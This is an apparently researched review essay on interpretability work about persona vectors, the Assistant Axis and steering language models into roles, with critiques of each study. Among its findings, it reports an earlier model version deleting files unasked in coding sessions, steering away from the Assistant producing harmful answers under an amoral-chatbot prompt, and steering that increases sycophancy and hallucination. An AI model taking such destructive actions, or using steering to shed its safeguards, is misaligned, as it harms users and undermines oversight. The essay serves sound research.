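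Suppose again that activations had only three numbers, with the Assistant at (5, 1, 0), and that there were only three roles: a pirate at (0, 4, 1), a hermit at (1, −3, 2) and a spy at (2, 2, −3). The average role is (1, 1, 0), so the axis is (4, 0, 0). Subtracting the axis from the Assistant's activations gives the average role, which matches none of the three characters. To get the pirate, a researcher would also have to add (−1, 3, 1). Subtracting more of the axis wouldn't produce the pirate, because it changes only the first number.

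In Lu and colleagues' test, the system prompt told the model to be an economist or a debugger, and steering made the model more willing to take on that role without reservation. The details that the prompt left open depended on the model, which is presumably why Qwen produced people and Gemma produced programs. Every prompt named a role, so the test doesn't show which character, if any, steering alone would produce.

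Distance from the Assistant also describes a character poorly. Lu and colleagues note that the angel and the demon are about equally far from it, so a novelist who wanted a demon would learn very little from knowing that a model had moved the right distance along the axis.

The subtraction also cancels out anything the Assistant and the roles have in common. If every character answers the user's question in full, as the Assistant would, steering along the axis may not change that habit. This matters because Danilov and colleagues found that features associated with the Assistant were still active while a model played roles.

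The axis is best seen as a way to weaken the model's default Assistant character. Eliciting a particular character in its place also requires something that specifies it, such as a prompt or another vector.

### The same direction before post-training

Lu and colleagues tested whether post-training creates the Assistant from nothing. If it does, the Assistant's axis should have little meaningful effect on a base model. They computed the axis in the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, then used it to steer the base versions.

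Base models can't be relied on to answer questions about themselves, so the researchers gave them sentence openings to complete. Some openings were about purpose, such as "My job is to", and others were about personality, such as "I would describe myself as". The models completed each opening 400 times at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised the completions, the researchers chose categories after seeing the summaries, and Claude then sorted the completions into those categories.

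Steering towards the Assistant made the speakers more like helpful human professionals, such as therapists and consultants. Speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose became less common in both models. The speakers also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits much from helpful humans in the pre-training text and later acquires other associations, such as being an AI. The results support the first part well, since a direction computed from chatbot answers made sensible changes to what a base model wrote about people's jobs. The second part has less support because the categories for a speaker's purpose didn't include an AI or a machine, so such speakers would have ended up under "other". They were probably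 rare, since the researchers would otherwise have seen them in the summaries, but the figures don't measure how rare.

Lu and colleagues repeated their analysis of the roles on the base version of Gemma and found almost the same components as in the tuned version, with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 for the top three. They recorded the base model's activations while it processed responses that the tuned model had already written. The match therefore shows that the base model distinguishes a bard's text from a consultant's in much the same way as the tuned model, but not that it would produce the same bard if it generated the responses itself.

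These experiments bear on whether post-training selects among existing characters or overwrites them. In Gemma, at least, the distinctions between characters survived post-training almost intact. This is encouraging for using vectors to bring back other characters, because the model still has those distinctions for a vector to act on.

### The axis in other languages

All of this work was in English. Yoo and colleagues later studied how a model plays characters in other languages. They computed a separate Assistant Axis for Qwen 3 32B in each of 31 languages, using their 30 roles and 50 of the original questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol translated the material.

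The axes differed considerably between languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis averaged 0.743 over the other 30 languages, and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Random variation explains little of this. The axes from two independent runs had a similarity of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the two languages had the same axis, their measured similarity would be about 0.93 (the square root of 0.969 × 0.886).

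Similarity to English rose with the amount of text available in a language (rank correlation 0.774). Yoo and colleagues estimated that amount from the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The axis was also longer in languages with more text (correlation 0.904), meaning the Assistant and the average role were further apart. Both trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, though they were weaker in Llama.

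Chinese was an exception. Although it has plenty of text and Qwen's developer is Chinese, its axis had a similarity of only 0.62 with the English one. It was also the longest axis, at 28.3 compared with 23.2 for English. One possible explanation, which Yoo and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that Qwen's Chinese Assistant may have an extra rule-following component, since Qwen models avoid some politically sensitive subjects in Chinese.

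Yoo and colleagues' conclusion that the model has no single representation of the Assistant across languages is too strong in one respect, because the axes for different languages seem to have had similar effects on its output. Venkatesh and Kurapath showed that this can happen even when vectors have low cosine similarity. Yoo and colleagues steered Qwen in nine languages while a prompt told it to play an amoral chatbot. Steering away from the Assistant along each language's own axis produced seriously harmful answers only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis did. The axes also had related meanings. When Yoo and colleagues broke each axis down into the words it made Qwen more likely to say, the first word was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages.

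Some of the difference may also come from how well Qwen can play roles in each language. In the languages with the most text, 82% of its responses played the role fully, against 38% in those with the least. If a model can barely play a pirate in Swahili, its pirate will be less distinct from its Assistant in that language, which would shorten the axis. Yoo and colleagues found the same trends when they used all the responses, including the poor ones, but this does not rule out weaker role-playing as a cause. No native speakers checked the translations.

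An English axis will probably work for steering a model in another language, but an axis computed in that language should work slightly better.

### How loosely the model is held

Lu and colleagues draw a general conclusion from their experiments. They say that post-training moves a model to the Assistant's region of persona space but "only loosely tethers" it there. Their reasoning depends on four claims:

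1. The role vectors give a reasonable map of the characters a model can play.
2. Position along the Assistant Axis measures how far the model is from being the Assistant.
3. Moving the activations along the axis changes whether the model behaves as the Assistant.
4. Ordinary conversations can move the activations a long way.

The map depends heavily on the list of roles. A language model generated the list, so it covers the characters a language model produces when asked for archetypes. Nearly all are one-word types, such as "spy" or "healer", and the list leaves out characters such as a tired nurse who is polite to patients and sharp with her sister. Lu and colleagues accept that the list is probably incomplete, but they are somewhat reassured that a few components describe most of the variation. This is weak evidence of broad coverage, since a list with many similar characters would also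 need few components.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's activations persona space explains. Across 18,777 of the Assistant's replies to ordinary chats, its components explained between 19.4% and 33.6%, depending on the model. They attribute the rest to things like content and syntax. A low figure doesn't in itself count against persona space, because a reply about tax has to differ from a reply about the weather. A bigger problem is that almost all of these replies presumably came from the same character. If so, this much variation along the persona components must reflect something besides who is speaking.

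The axis will contain differences in style as well as identity, because the Assistant tends to write organised, neutral explanations and a bard or a hermit doesn't. The traits at its two ends suggest this too. Those nearest the Assistant include "transparent" and "grounded", and those furthest away include "enigmatic" and "dramatic". Lu and colleagues also found that a model moved away from the Assistant when a user asked it to make a piece of writing rougher and more ironic, even though a model that grants such a request is still being a helpful assistant.

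But style can't be the full explanation, because some steered answers changed identity while keeping much the same manner. When Qwen was playing a secretary, steering made it call itself Evelyn Carter instead of Qwen, and it then asked politely how it could help. A researcher could separate style from identity by comparing the Assistant writing like a poet with a poet writing like the Assistant. If the axis measures identity, only the first should stay near the Assistant's end.

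The causal claim has the best support. Steering along the axis changed answers to direct questions about identity in the expected direction in all three models. The evidence is still limited because Lu and colleagues chose roles close to the Assistant and always named the role in the prompt. They also reported no comparison with a random direction of the same length, which would have shown how much of the change came from simply disturbing the model.

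To study ordinary conversations, Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in four kinds of chat, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns per kind. Qwen stayed in the Assistant's range when it helped with code or writing, but moved well away from it in emotional, therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users, although Gemma also moved away in some writing tasks.

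The model's position on the axis seems to depend a good deal on what the user has just said, whereas the word "tether" suggests that it drifts further out as the conversation goes on. The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one conversation, a user cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, which moved it far from the Assistant. A series of practical questions then brought it back into the normal range, although the user never withdrew the role. Lu and colleagues describe this as an "Assistant attractor".

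The models are easy to move away from the Assistant and easy to move back. But we can't tell whether their hold on the Assistant is unusually loose, because none of these experiments measured how firmly a model stays in any other character. If a model told to play a pirate dropped the role after two unrelated questions, the Assistant would seem fairly stable by comparison.

The models' age is another concern. All three were open models of moderate size with no reasoning training, or with reasoning switched off, and Lu and colleagues note that none was at the frontier even at the time. Current models have had much more post-training, which might keep them more firmly in character.

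Some developers describe steering experiments on their own frontier models in system cards, which report how a model was tested before release. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, includes experiments with persona vectors on an earlier version of that model. The researchers took records of coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked. They cut each record off just before the destructive step and let the model continue. Steering with vectors for traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions. These vectors were also more active in the finished model than in its base version when both read the same text.

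This is good evidence that trait vectors work on a much more capable model, and that post-training moved the model along some of them. But these are traits of a careful assistant, so steering towards them changes how the Assistant works without replacing it. The experiments measured deliberation and damage rather than identity, so they don't show whether a frontier model would introduce itself as Alex Carter if it were steered away from the Assistant and told that it was a debugger.

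## Whether a character replaces the Assistant or is added to it

There are two simple accounts of what happens when a tuned model answers as Jamy, the janitor at a CD store. Either Jamy is a separate speaker who replaces the Assistant while the role lasts, or the speaker is still the Assistant, with a janitor's voice and interests added. A friendly reply from Jamy fits both accounts, so researchers have to look at the activations to distinguish them.

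The accounts predict different SAE feature activity. If Jamy is a separate speaker, the features that make the model behave like the Assistant should be inactive in his replies, as they should be for a character in a story. If he is the Assistant with additions, those features should stay active alongside new ones. A role could also keep some of the Assistant's habits and lose others.

The distinction matters for producing a convincing character. Marks and colleagues compare one persona playing another to an actor playing a part. The actor may play the part faithfully, setting personal aims aside, or may distort it to serve those aims. If the Assistant plays every role and is not entirely faithful, a prompt for a villain may produce one who repeatedly checks on the user's wellbeing.

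### Comparing the Assistant, roles and stories

Danilov and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-3-4B-IT in an August 2026 study. They took 100 everyday remarks and requests and rewrote each in 75 ways, so that the user expressed one of 25 emotions about the model, themselves or a third person. In one version, the user is overjoyed that an airline has agreed to pay for a broken luggage handle. Gemma answered all 7,500 messages as itself. It then answered them in each of the four roles, after a short prompt such as "You are a dog named Poppy", with some messages adapted to the role. Gemma also wrote 5,000 story openings in which a character expressed one of the emotions. This made 42,500 samples, each with 50 tokens of output.

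The researchers split the activations at layers 9, 17 and 22 into SAE features. They looked only at tokens likely to carry information about the speaker: the markers between the user's message and the reply, "you" in the message, and "I" in the reply. They discarded features that seldom fired, depended on the exact wording of the prompt, or fired about equally often in stories, in the Assistant's replies and in all four roles.

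To find out what the remaining features did, they steered each one up and down on twelve new prompts. Four prompts addressed the Assistant, four assigned a role and four asked for a story. An LLM judge compared the 72 steered outputs for each feature with unsteered ones. They kept only the features with a consistent effect, which left 108 at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22.

Fifteen of these made other speakers more like the Assistant. Four brought in the Assistant as a commentator. When the researchers raised one of the four while Gemma was playing Lyra, an elven archivist, the model stopped speaking as Lyra and began to analyse her personality. The other eleven gave a character one of the Assistant's habits or part of its identity. When the researchers raised one of these, the model still spoke as Lyra but kept asking whether the user had any questions.

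### What roles keep and what they lose

The eleven features for habits and identity fired in 83% of the Assistant's replies on average, 51% of the role replies and 2% of the stories, according to *The Assistant in Disguise*, a forum post about the study. The averages hide large differences between features, as these five show.

| Effect of raising the feature | Assistant | Jamy (janitor) | Jane (teacher) | Robot | Poppy (dog) | Stories |
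|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforts the user and validates their feelings (143) | 99.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Describes itself as an AI (2575) | 94.9% | 74.3% | 77.3% | 98.9% | 47.0% | 21.1% |
| Asks whether the user has questions (972) | 85.1% | 89.9% | 100% | 61.0% | 8.9% | 0% |
| Says it is here to help and chat (2439) | 85.4% | 8.4% | 28.5% | 69.3% | 14.2% | 0.1% |
| Becomes an overeager assistant (1697) | 82.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% | 2.3% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

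Every role kept the feature for comforting the user, though in three of the four it was about half as strong as in the Assistant. The feature for an AI identity fired in most of the janitor's replies, even though nothing in his prompt suggested that he was an AI. But the feature for an overeager assistant was almost entirely absent from the roles. A role seems to remove part of the Assistant and build on the rest, so neither replacement nor addition alone describes what happens.

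The differences between speakers grow in later layers. The Assistant and all four roles shared 24 features at layer 9, 20 at layer 17 and 9 at layer 22. Poppy had a feature for dogs at layer 9, and features for childlike and animal behaviour were active by layer 17. The features at layer 22 were more specific, such as one for fidgeting.

Danilov and colleagues conclude that roles retain a core of the Assistant that story characters lack. Across the three layers, 98 of the features the researchers kept were active at similar levels in the Assistant and the roles, compared with 12 for the Assistant and the stories.

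### Immersive Simulation Mode

Roles and stories also share a mode that the default Assistant mostly lacks, which Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode. In it, the model writes from a character's perspective, with gestures, sensations and a distinctive voice. They identified the mode mainly through two features at layer 9, 4360 and 133. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each feature fired at least once.

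| Feature | Assistant | Jane | Other three roles | Stories on request | Stories continued from an opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4360 | 7.7% | 98.3% | 91–100% | 100% | 20.5% |
| 133 | 4.3% | 45.0% | 97.5–100% | 100% | 100% |

Feature 4360 is active on only 1–3% of tokens, mainly just before the reply begins. It seems to help start an immersive passage when a user asks for one, which would explain why it is rarely active when the model continues an existing story. Feature 133 stays active through stretches of a character's speech. Its lower figure for Jane, the English teacher, makes sense because she already sounds much like the Assistant.

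Raising either feature makes characters more literary. With feature 133 raised, even the default Assistant answered a question about its name by calling itself a complex network of code and then describing sunlight on a screen.

Lowering feature 133 has the opposite effect. Without steering, Lyra adjusts her spectacles, smooths her velvet robe and introduces herself as Lyra Silversong, archivist of the Grand Repository of Eldoria. With the feature lowered, she says, "Okay, hello! I'm Lyra, and I'm the archivist here." When asked for a story about a robot, the steered model announces the story before telling it. Danilov and colleagues describe the result as the Assistant attempting to portray a character, and the effect was strongest when they lowered both features together. The difference is especially clear with a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B. When they lowered it, Lyra called herself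 "an expert in information management, classification, and retrieval", which sounds more like a job description than an elf speaking.

No feature was found that added only the Assistant's way of speaking. The Assistant's plain manner seems to remain when the immersive features are inactive. A character's immersive way of speaking therefore looks like an addition to the Assistant, because turning it down brings back the default voice.

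The mode may also help explain the theatrical voice Lu and colleagues produced by steering strongly away from the Assistant. If that steering activates features like 133, it would add literary style to any role, including that of a statistician. Nobody has yet checked this in the models Lu and colleagues used.

### Entering the mode without a role

Gemma sometimes enters the mode when nobody has asked for a character. Feature 133 fired most often when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), and less often when they were playful (about 6%). In one playful message, a user quarrelling with a coworker over a shared drive called the model a "wise digital oracle". Gemma answered with a stage direction about adjusting its digital spectacles and humming. When the researchers lowered feature 133, Gemma offered to help settle the disagreement and asked what it was about.

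Llama's equivalent feature never fired in the Assistant's first replies, so Danilov and colleagues tried longer conversations. Each conversation opened with one of 12 emotional or 12 neutral messages, and another language model played the user for ten turns. In the emotional conversations, Gemma was in the mode from the first turn, while Llama reached the level of its role replies by the fourth turn. One conversation began with a user who felt incompetent at tiling a kitchen. By the tenth turn, Llama was describing its cheek against the user's hair as it guided their hand to the putty knife. Both models stayed out of the mode in the neutral conversations.

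This shows how far a conversation can go but gives little idea of how often it happens, because the researchers chose emotional messages that they knew triggered the mode in Gemma and told the simulated user to maintain the mood and deepen the immersion. The results fit Lu and colleagues' finding that emotionally vulnerable users often cause drift along the Assistant Axis.

### How well the evidence holds up

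The contrast between roles and stories owes something to how Danilov and colleagues filtered the features. They measured how evenly each feature's activity was spread over six categories, namely the Assistant, the four roles and the stories. Let pᵢ be a category's share of the total when the feature's six firing rates are added together. The measure is the normalised entropy

H = −(1/ln 6) Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

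The score equals 1 when a feature fires equally often in all six groups of text, and the researchers discarded every feature that scored above 0.95. A feature that fired in every reply from the Assistant and the roles, but in no stories, would score 0.90 and be kept. If it also fired in a fifth of the stories, it would score 0.955 and be discarded. The feature for an AI identity, which fired in 21% of stories, was narrowly kept at 0.949. The filter was meant to remove features that carry no information about the speaker, but it would also have removed the features for most habits that the Assistant shares with both roles and story characters.

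The prompts also differ in that the Assistant and role samples have an emotional user waiting for an answer, while a request for a story contains nobody to comfort. A dog might well comfort an upset owner even if the role kept nothing of the Assistant, so the feature for comforting the user may represent a response to distress that is not specific to any speaker. The feature for an AI identity is better evidence that roles keep something of the Assistant, since a janitor has no reason to think of himself as an AI.

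How these features are interpreted depends partly on the LLM judge, which agreed with a human annotator on about 92% of outputs about whether a described effect was present. This supports the judge's labels for individual outputs. But the researchers sorted the features into kinds by hand, and people could still disagree about whether "comforts the user" is a trait of the Assistant.

They also steered with 50 random directions per layer. Between 40% and 72% of these had some consistent effect, but none made a character more like the Assistant. This is a useful check at layer 9, where 7% of the real features did so. At the later layers only 1–2% did, so a few dozen random directions would probably not have shown the effect anyway.

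Four roles, short replies and a model with four billion parameters are a narrow basis for a general claim. Danilov and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B with separately trained SAEs. Nine comparable features fired in 74% of the Assistant's replies, 56% of role replies and almost no stories, so the result is not specific to Gemma. But the second experiment used the same messages, roles and filters, so it has the same weaknesses.

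Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had it play historical figures such as Darwin, and trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones by the model's activations. They then tested falsehoods that the figure would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through the luminiferous aether. Even after they fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character, these falsehoods moved only 5% of the way from the average false statement to the average true one. They report that prompting, too, changed what the model said much more than how it represented the truth.

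The role still had some internal effect. For all 15 characters, the prompted model represented falsehoods the figure would have believed as closer to true than falsehoods the figure would have rejected. The model apparently kept track of Darwin's beliefs without losing its own representation of the facts. Something similar can happen with values. *PersonaScope*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, describes a version of GPT-4.1 that introduced itself as Voldemort but refused, in the Assistant's usual words, to explain how a leader could silence critical journalists.

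A short role prompt probably leaves much of the Assistant in place in most cases. There is weaker evidence that characters in stories have none of the Assistant in them.

### Getting further from the Assistant

The features that roles retain make it harder to elicit a character by steering as well as by prompting. The Assistant Axis leaves out any habit that the roles keep at full strength. The comforting feature was weaker in most roles, so part of it would remain in the axis, but steering along the axis would be an indirect way to remove it. A writer who wants a cold villain might do better to describe the villain in the prompt and lower the comforting feature directly. Danilov and colleagues steered features to find out what the features did, but did not test whether combining a prompt with steering makes better characters.

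Asking for a story may be simpler. In Gemma, requested stories activated the immersive features at least as reliably as role prompts did, and activated the Assistant's features much less. Feature 133 still fired every time when the model continued a story from an opening. This suggests that an author could supply the first lines instead of requesting a story, which might also avoid an announcement that a story is coming.

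But nobody has shown that the same character is further from the Assistant in a story than in a role. The characters in Danilov and colleagues' stories differed from the four roles and weren't answering a user. A fairer test would have the same upset customer speak to Jamy in both formats, with Jamy's reply written as dialogue in the story. If the comforting feature stayed active in both, the large gap in the original experiment would have come mostly from the situation.

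Some evidence also suggests that the Assistant can affect text in which it isn't speaking. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model was completing the user's words, so neither result should have been more likely. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across variants of the test, the base version usually split close to evenly between the two. The Assistant's preferences might therefore influence what happens in a story even when a character lacks the Assistant's manner.

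Stories are also awkward for live conversation. To use a story character as a simulated customer, a program would have to insert each new message into the narrative, then extract the customer's next line.

### Whether a persona is a separate mind

Philosophers have also begun to ask where one mind would end and another begin, if language models have minds at all. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that persona vectors bear on the answer. They start from the view that a mind should have fairly coherent beliefs and values. A whole model doesn't easily meet this standard, because its behavior varies so much between conversations. Many philosophers therefore think a better candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of which computers run it.

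A single conversation can also change character, as when a model slides from being the Assistant into claiming to be a conscious being. Beckmann and Butlin propose that personas could mark the boundaries here. Their case rests on three hypotheses:

1. A persona vector controls behaviour in nearly all situations, so one direction can change many apparently unrelated answers.
2. These vectors together form a space with few dimensions.
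3. The space contains stable regions that a model tends to enter and resists leaving, each with its own coherent set of values.

If all three are true, a persona has the coherence that a whole model lacks. On what Beckmann and Butlin call the instance-persona view, each stretch of a conversation within one region is a mind, so a conversation that changes persona contains two minds in succession. On the model-persona view, the mind is the machinery that produces a persona wherever it appears, so millions of people talking to the Assistant would be talking to one mind. Beckmann and Butlin don't choose between these views and the virtual instance view, and argue only that all three deserve to be taken seriously.

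Their proposal reserves the word "persona" for stable profiles, such as the Assistant and the malicious character that can emerge from narrow training, so it does not count every role as a mind. They treat a role such as Darwin as a shallow profile on top of a persona, partly because of Sturgeon and colleagues' results. Jamy, who keeps many of the Assistant's features, would presumably be the Assistant playing a role.

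Beckmann and Butlin support their view partly with a small steering experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. As a model writes, it stores activations from earlier tokens and uses them to produce later ones. Beckmann and Butlin left the text unchanged but shifted the stored activations for the model's own past replies by about 15% along the Assistant Axis. When asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" without the shift and a language model with it. A persona therefore seems to last partly because the model draws on its own earlier activations. A character might also outlast the steering that produced it if the program keeps the steered activations in memory.

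One objection is that a persona is more like a personality than a person. People can change greatly and remain the same person, and two people can have similar temperaments. Beckmann and Butlin discuss Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod passed through his brain. We still regard him as the same man. They reply that bodily continuity matters for humans but may not matter for software. They find it harder to answer the point that Gage kept his memories. A new persona likewise has access to everything the model represented under the old one, so if it were a separate mind, it would start out already connected to another mind's past.

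The model-persona view has the reverse problem. Two conversations with the same persona share no memories, so one user could convince the persona that an event happened while another convinced it that the event didn't. Beckmann and Butlin compare these conversations to branches from a common starting point, and argue that different experiences explain the different beliefs.

It is also unclear whether personas have representations of their own. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. Under the default Assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but under an "evil" persona it became strongly active for phishing. Beckmann and Butlin take this as support for their views, since the values belong to whichever persona is active. But both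 personas use the same direction, which also fits a single mind whose preferences change.

Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, describe Jonathan Birch's position that the characters are projections by the user and have no mental states. Birch argues in part that little besides the transcript connects one step of the model's processing to the next. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the stored information includes far more than the transcript, such as plans. For example, Claude represented the word "rabbit" before it began a line of verse ending in that word. This is good evidence that the processing is continuous, but continuity alone doesn't make something a mind.

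The third hypothesis has the least support, and the model-persona view depends on it. Lu and colleagues' map shows the main directions in which characters differ, but principal component analysis doesn't test whether there are gaps between groups of characters. A more direct test would be to steer a model in small steps from the Assistant towards a malicious persona. If its values changed abruptly, and the model tended to return to one side or the other when steering stopped, that would be evidence of separate regions. A smooth change would suggest that any boundary between the two personas was the researcher's choice.

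## Which traits and characters a single vector can produce

A researcher can compute a vector for almost any trait that a model will act out on request. Some of these vectors transform the model's answers, while others barely change them. Two surveys, one of 53 traits and one of 50 behaviours, give a fair idea of which characters are easy to produce with a vector, though the surveys' explanations are less reliable than their measurements.

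### A map of 53 traits

In July 2026, Zeng and colleagues published a broader study of 53 traits, computing a vector for each in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Seventeen of the traits describe how a therapist might behave, such as empathy or premature reassurance. Nineteen are general, such as sarcasm and optimism. Eight describe a teacher of young children, and nine, such as resourcefulness, describe an AI agent at work.

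They measured two numbers for each trait. The baseline, B, is the average score for trait expression, out of 100, without steering. The gain, Δ, is the rise in that score between no steering and the strongest setting, α = 2.5, averaged over all the layers they tried. They then sorted the traits into three classes:

- A trait is natural if the model already shows it strongly and steering adds little (B ≥ 70 and Δ ≤ 10).
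- A trait is steerable if the model shows less of it by default and steering adds a good deal (B < 70 and Δ ≥ 10, with the score tending to rise with strength in at least one layer).
- A trait is intractable if the model shows less of it by default and steering adds little (B < 70 and Δ ≤ 10), or if the procedure yields no usable vector.

| Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable | Mean gain |
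|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 18.4 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 11.6 |
| General (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 21.4 | 7 / 7 / 4 | 11.3 |
| Teacher (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 8.1 | 1 / 7 / 0 | 3.7 |
| AI agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 3.8 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 2.4 |

The counts for gpt-oss-20b exclude "evil" because the model refused to write examples of that trait. A failed extraction of this kind does not prove that the model lacks the trait.

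The natural traits are mostly ones that a developer would want in an assistant, including patience, trustworthiness and all nine agent traits. The largest gains came from traits that a developer would try to avoid. In Qwen, steering raised hyperbole by 42 points, impoliteness by 41, and rigid adherence to protocol and hallucination (inventing facts) by 39 each. In gpt-oss, the largest gains were in hyperbole (46), playful creativity (40), excessive validation (35) and sycophancy (33). Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering mostly amplifies what a model's defaults exclude. This makes steering useful for producing characters unlike the Assistant, such as a bore or a flatterer, who need those traits.

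A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of the seventeen therapist traits desirable. Six of those were natural in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits was natural in either. The exception was an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation. The agreement is close, but several of the undesirable traits have names that already describe faults, such as "excessive validation" and "over-pathologizing", so one would expect a competent assistant to avoid them.

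The two models differed most on the general traits, of which sixteen were steerable in Qwen and only seven in gpt-oss. Zeng and colleagues suggest that post-training fixed gpt-oss more firmly towards some dispositions and against others. That may be right, but they set steering strength in raw units, so the same α may have steered gpt-oss more weakly.

### How much of the pattern comes from the scoring

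Scores stop at 100, so a trait that starts at 95 can gain at most 5 points, however good its vector is. This limit explains some of the contrast between natural and steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues could predict most of the labels without steering, using only the baseline score and whether the model refused to write examples. The predictions matched the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss, so the map largely reflects how the two models behave without steering.

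Testing whether the vector for a natural trait works requires subtracting it and seeing whether the trait fades. Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically, so their map doesn't show whether subtracting an empathy vector would remove the Assistant's warmth.

The questions also helped some traits look natural. One question about goal-orientation describes a research project that keeps drifting off topic and asks how to bring it back, so any sensible answer is goal-oriented. One humour question is "Tell me a joke." In gpt-oss, which scored as naturally humorous, adding the humour vector lowered the humour score by 27 points. Perhaps the model was already joking when asked to, and steering interfered with that.

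Averaging over layers, by contrast, makes vectors look weaker than they would be in practice, because a user would choose the layer that works. If a vector raised a trait by 45 points at one layer out of five and did nothing at the others, its average gain would be 45/5 = 9 points, and the trait would count as intractable.

Zeng and colleagues did not compare their vectors with random ones of the same length. This matters more for hallucination than for impoliteness, which is harder to produce by accident. A random vector that confused the model would make it write false statements, and a judge could score those as hallucination. The judge was gpt-oss-20b, so it graded its own answers for half of the map. It is somewhat reassuring that its scores followed a similar pattern to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits in a third model. Moving the cutoff for gain from 10 to 5 or 15 changed the labels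 of up to ten traits per model, but the agent traits stayed almost entirely natural and Qwen's general traits stayed more steerable than those of gpt-oss.

Despite these problems, it is believable that a single vector often has a strong effect on a trait the Assistant normally lacks. The labels for individual traits are much less certain.

### Traits, pirates and public figures

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, including whole identities. These identities included public figures such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing, and "persona archetypes" such as pirates, vegan advocates and athletes. The other behaviours included personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, and matters of style such as double spacing.

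Each vector was computed in the usual way, from five pairs of contrasting prompts and twenty questions. The vectors were added at layer 15, at strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. For comparison, the same model was instead told who it was before being asked the question. The table gives the average trait expression scores.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
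| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

On average, steering matched prompting at producing traits but was far worse at portraying people. Some traits differed from the average. Steering produced over 60 points more hallucination than prompting, but a weaker psychopathic trait than prompting the same model did. For style, steering could produce double spacing but was often worse than prompting at making the model write in capital letters.

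Trait expression rose with steering strength to a peak at low or moderate settings, then fell. Coherence and relevance to the question fell from the start and were close to zero at the highest strengths. The loss of coherence probably contributed to the later fall in trait expression, since a judge can't recognise a trait in text that makes no sense.

Steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, against about 88 with prompting. For relevance they averaged 44.0, while prompted Llama and prompted GPT-4.1 averaged 78.6 and 82.4, though not necessarily in that order. A steered model often began acting out the behaviour and stopped addressing the question. But Bas and Novak describe these figures as averages across all trials. If those trials include steering strengths near 20, the figures exaggerate how much steering reduces coherence and relevance at a sensible strength.

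Bas and Novak found that the distance between the examples for and against a behaviour did not predict how well its vector worked across their 50 behaviours (correlation −0.045). The number of examples mattered more. Vectors made from larger sets could be applied at higher strength before quality collapsed, at least for the vegan character whose results they plot.

### What a fixed vector can carry

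Bas and Novak argue that steering works better for traits than for specific people because a vector can shift a model's dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. A disposition, such as anxiety or a tendency to flatter, changes how a model responds to almost anything. Playing Marie Curie also requires knowing facts, such as her discovery of radium, so a model steered to play her may have the right manner but little else.

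Llama scored 89.1 on public figures when given a prompt, so it must already represent a good deal about people like Curie without being given their biographies. This doesn't explain why a few words in a prompt make that knowledge available when a vector doesn't.

Averaging is a likely reason. Suppose that Curie's birthplace comes up under only one of the twenty questions used to make her vector. Five prompts and twenty questions give 100 responses, so the birthplace appears in 5 of them. If mentioning it adds a component of size s to a response's average activation, the mean over all the responses contains

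(5/100) × s = s/20

Curie's serious, scientific tone appears in every response, so the vector contains it at full strength but her birthplace at only a twentieth of full strength. Raising the steering strength enough to restore the birthplace would also multiply the tone by twenty. With a prompt, the model can instead attend to the name at each new token and retrieve whatever is relevant to the question.

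Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, recorded how a user's statement, such as one giving their dog's name, changed the activations of two Qwen3.5 models, then added that change back in a later conversation. The models correctly used such facts in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96–98% when the statement was in the prompt. At a higher strength, the reply to a question about the dog's name repeated the word "Pepper" over and over. Leanings such as being vegetarian carried over, but only within a narrow range of strengths.

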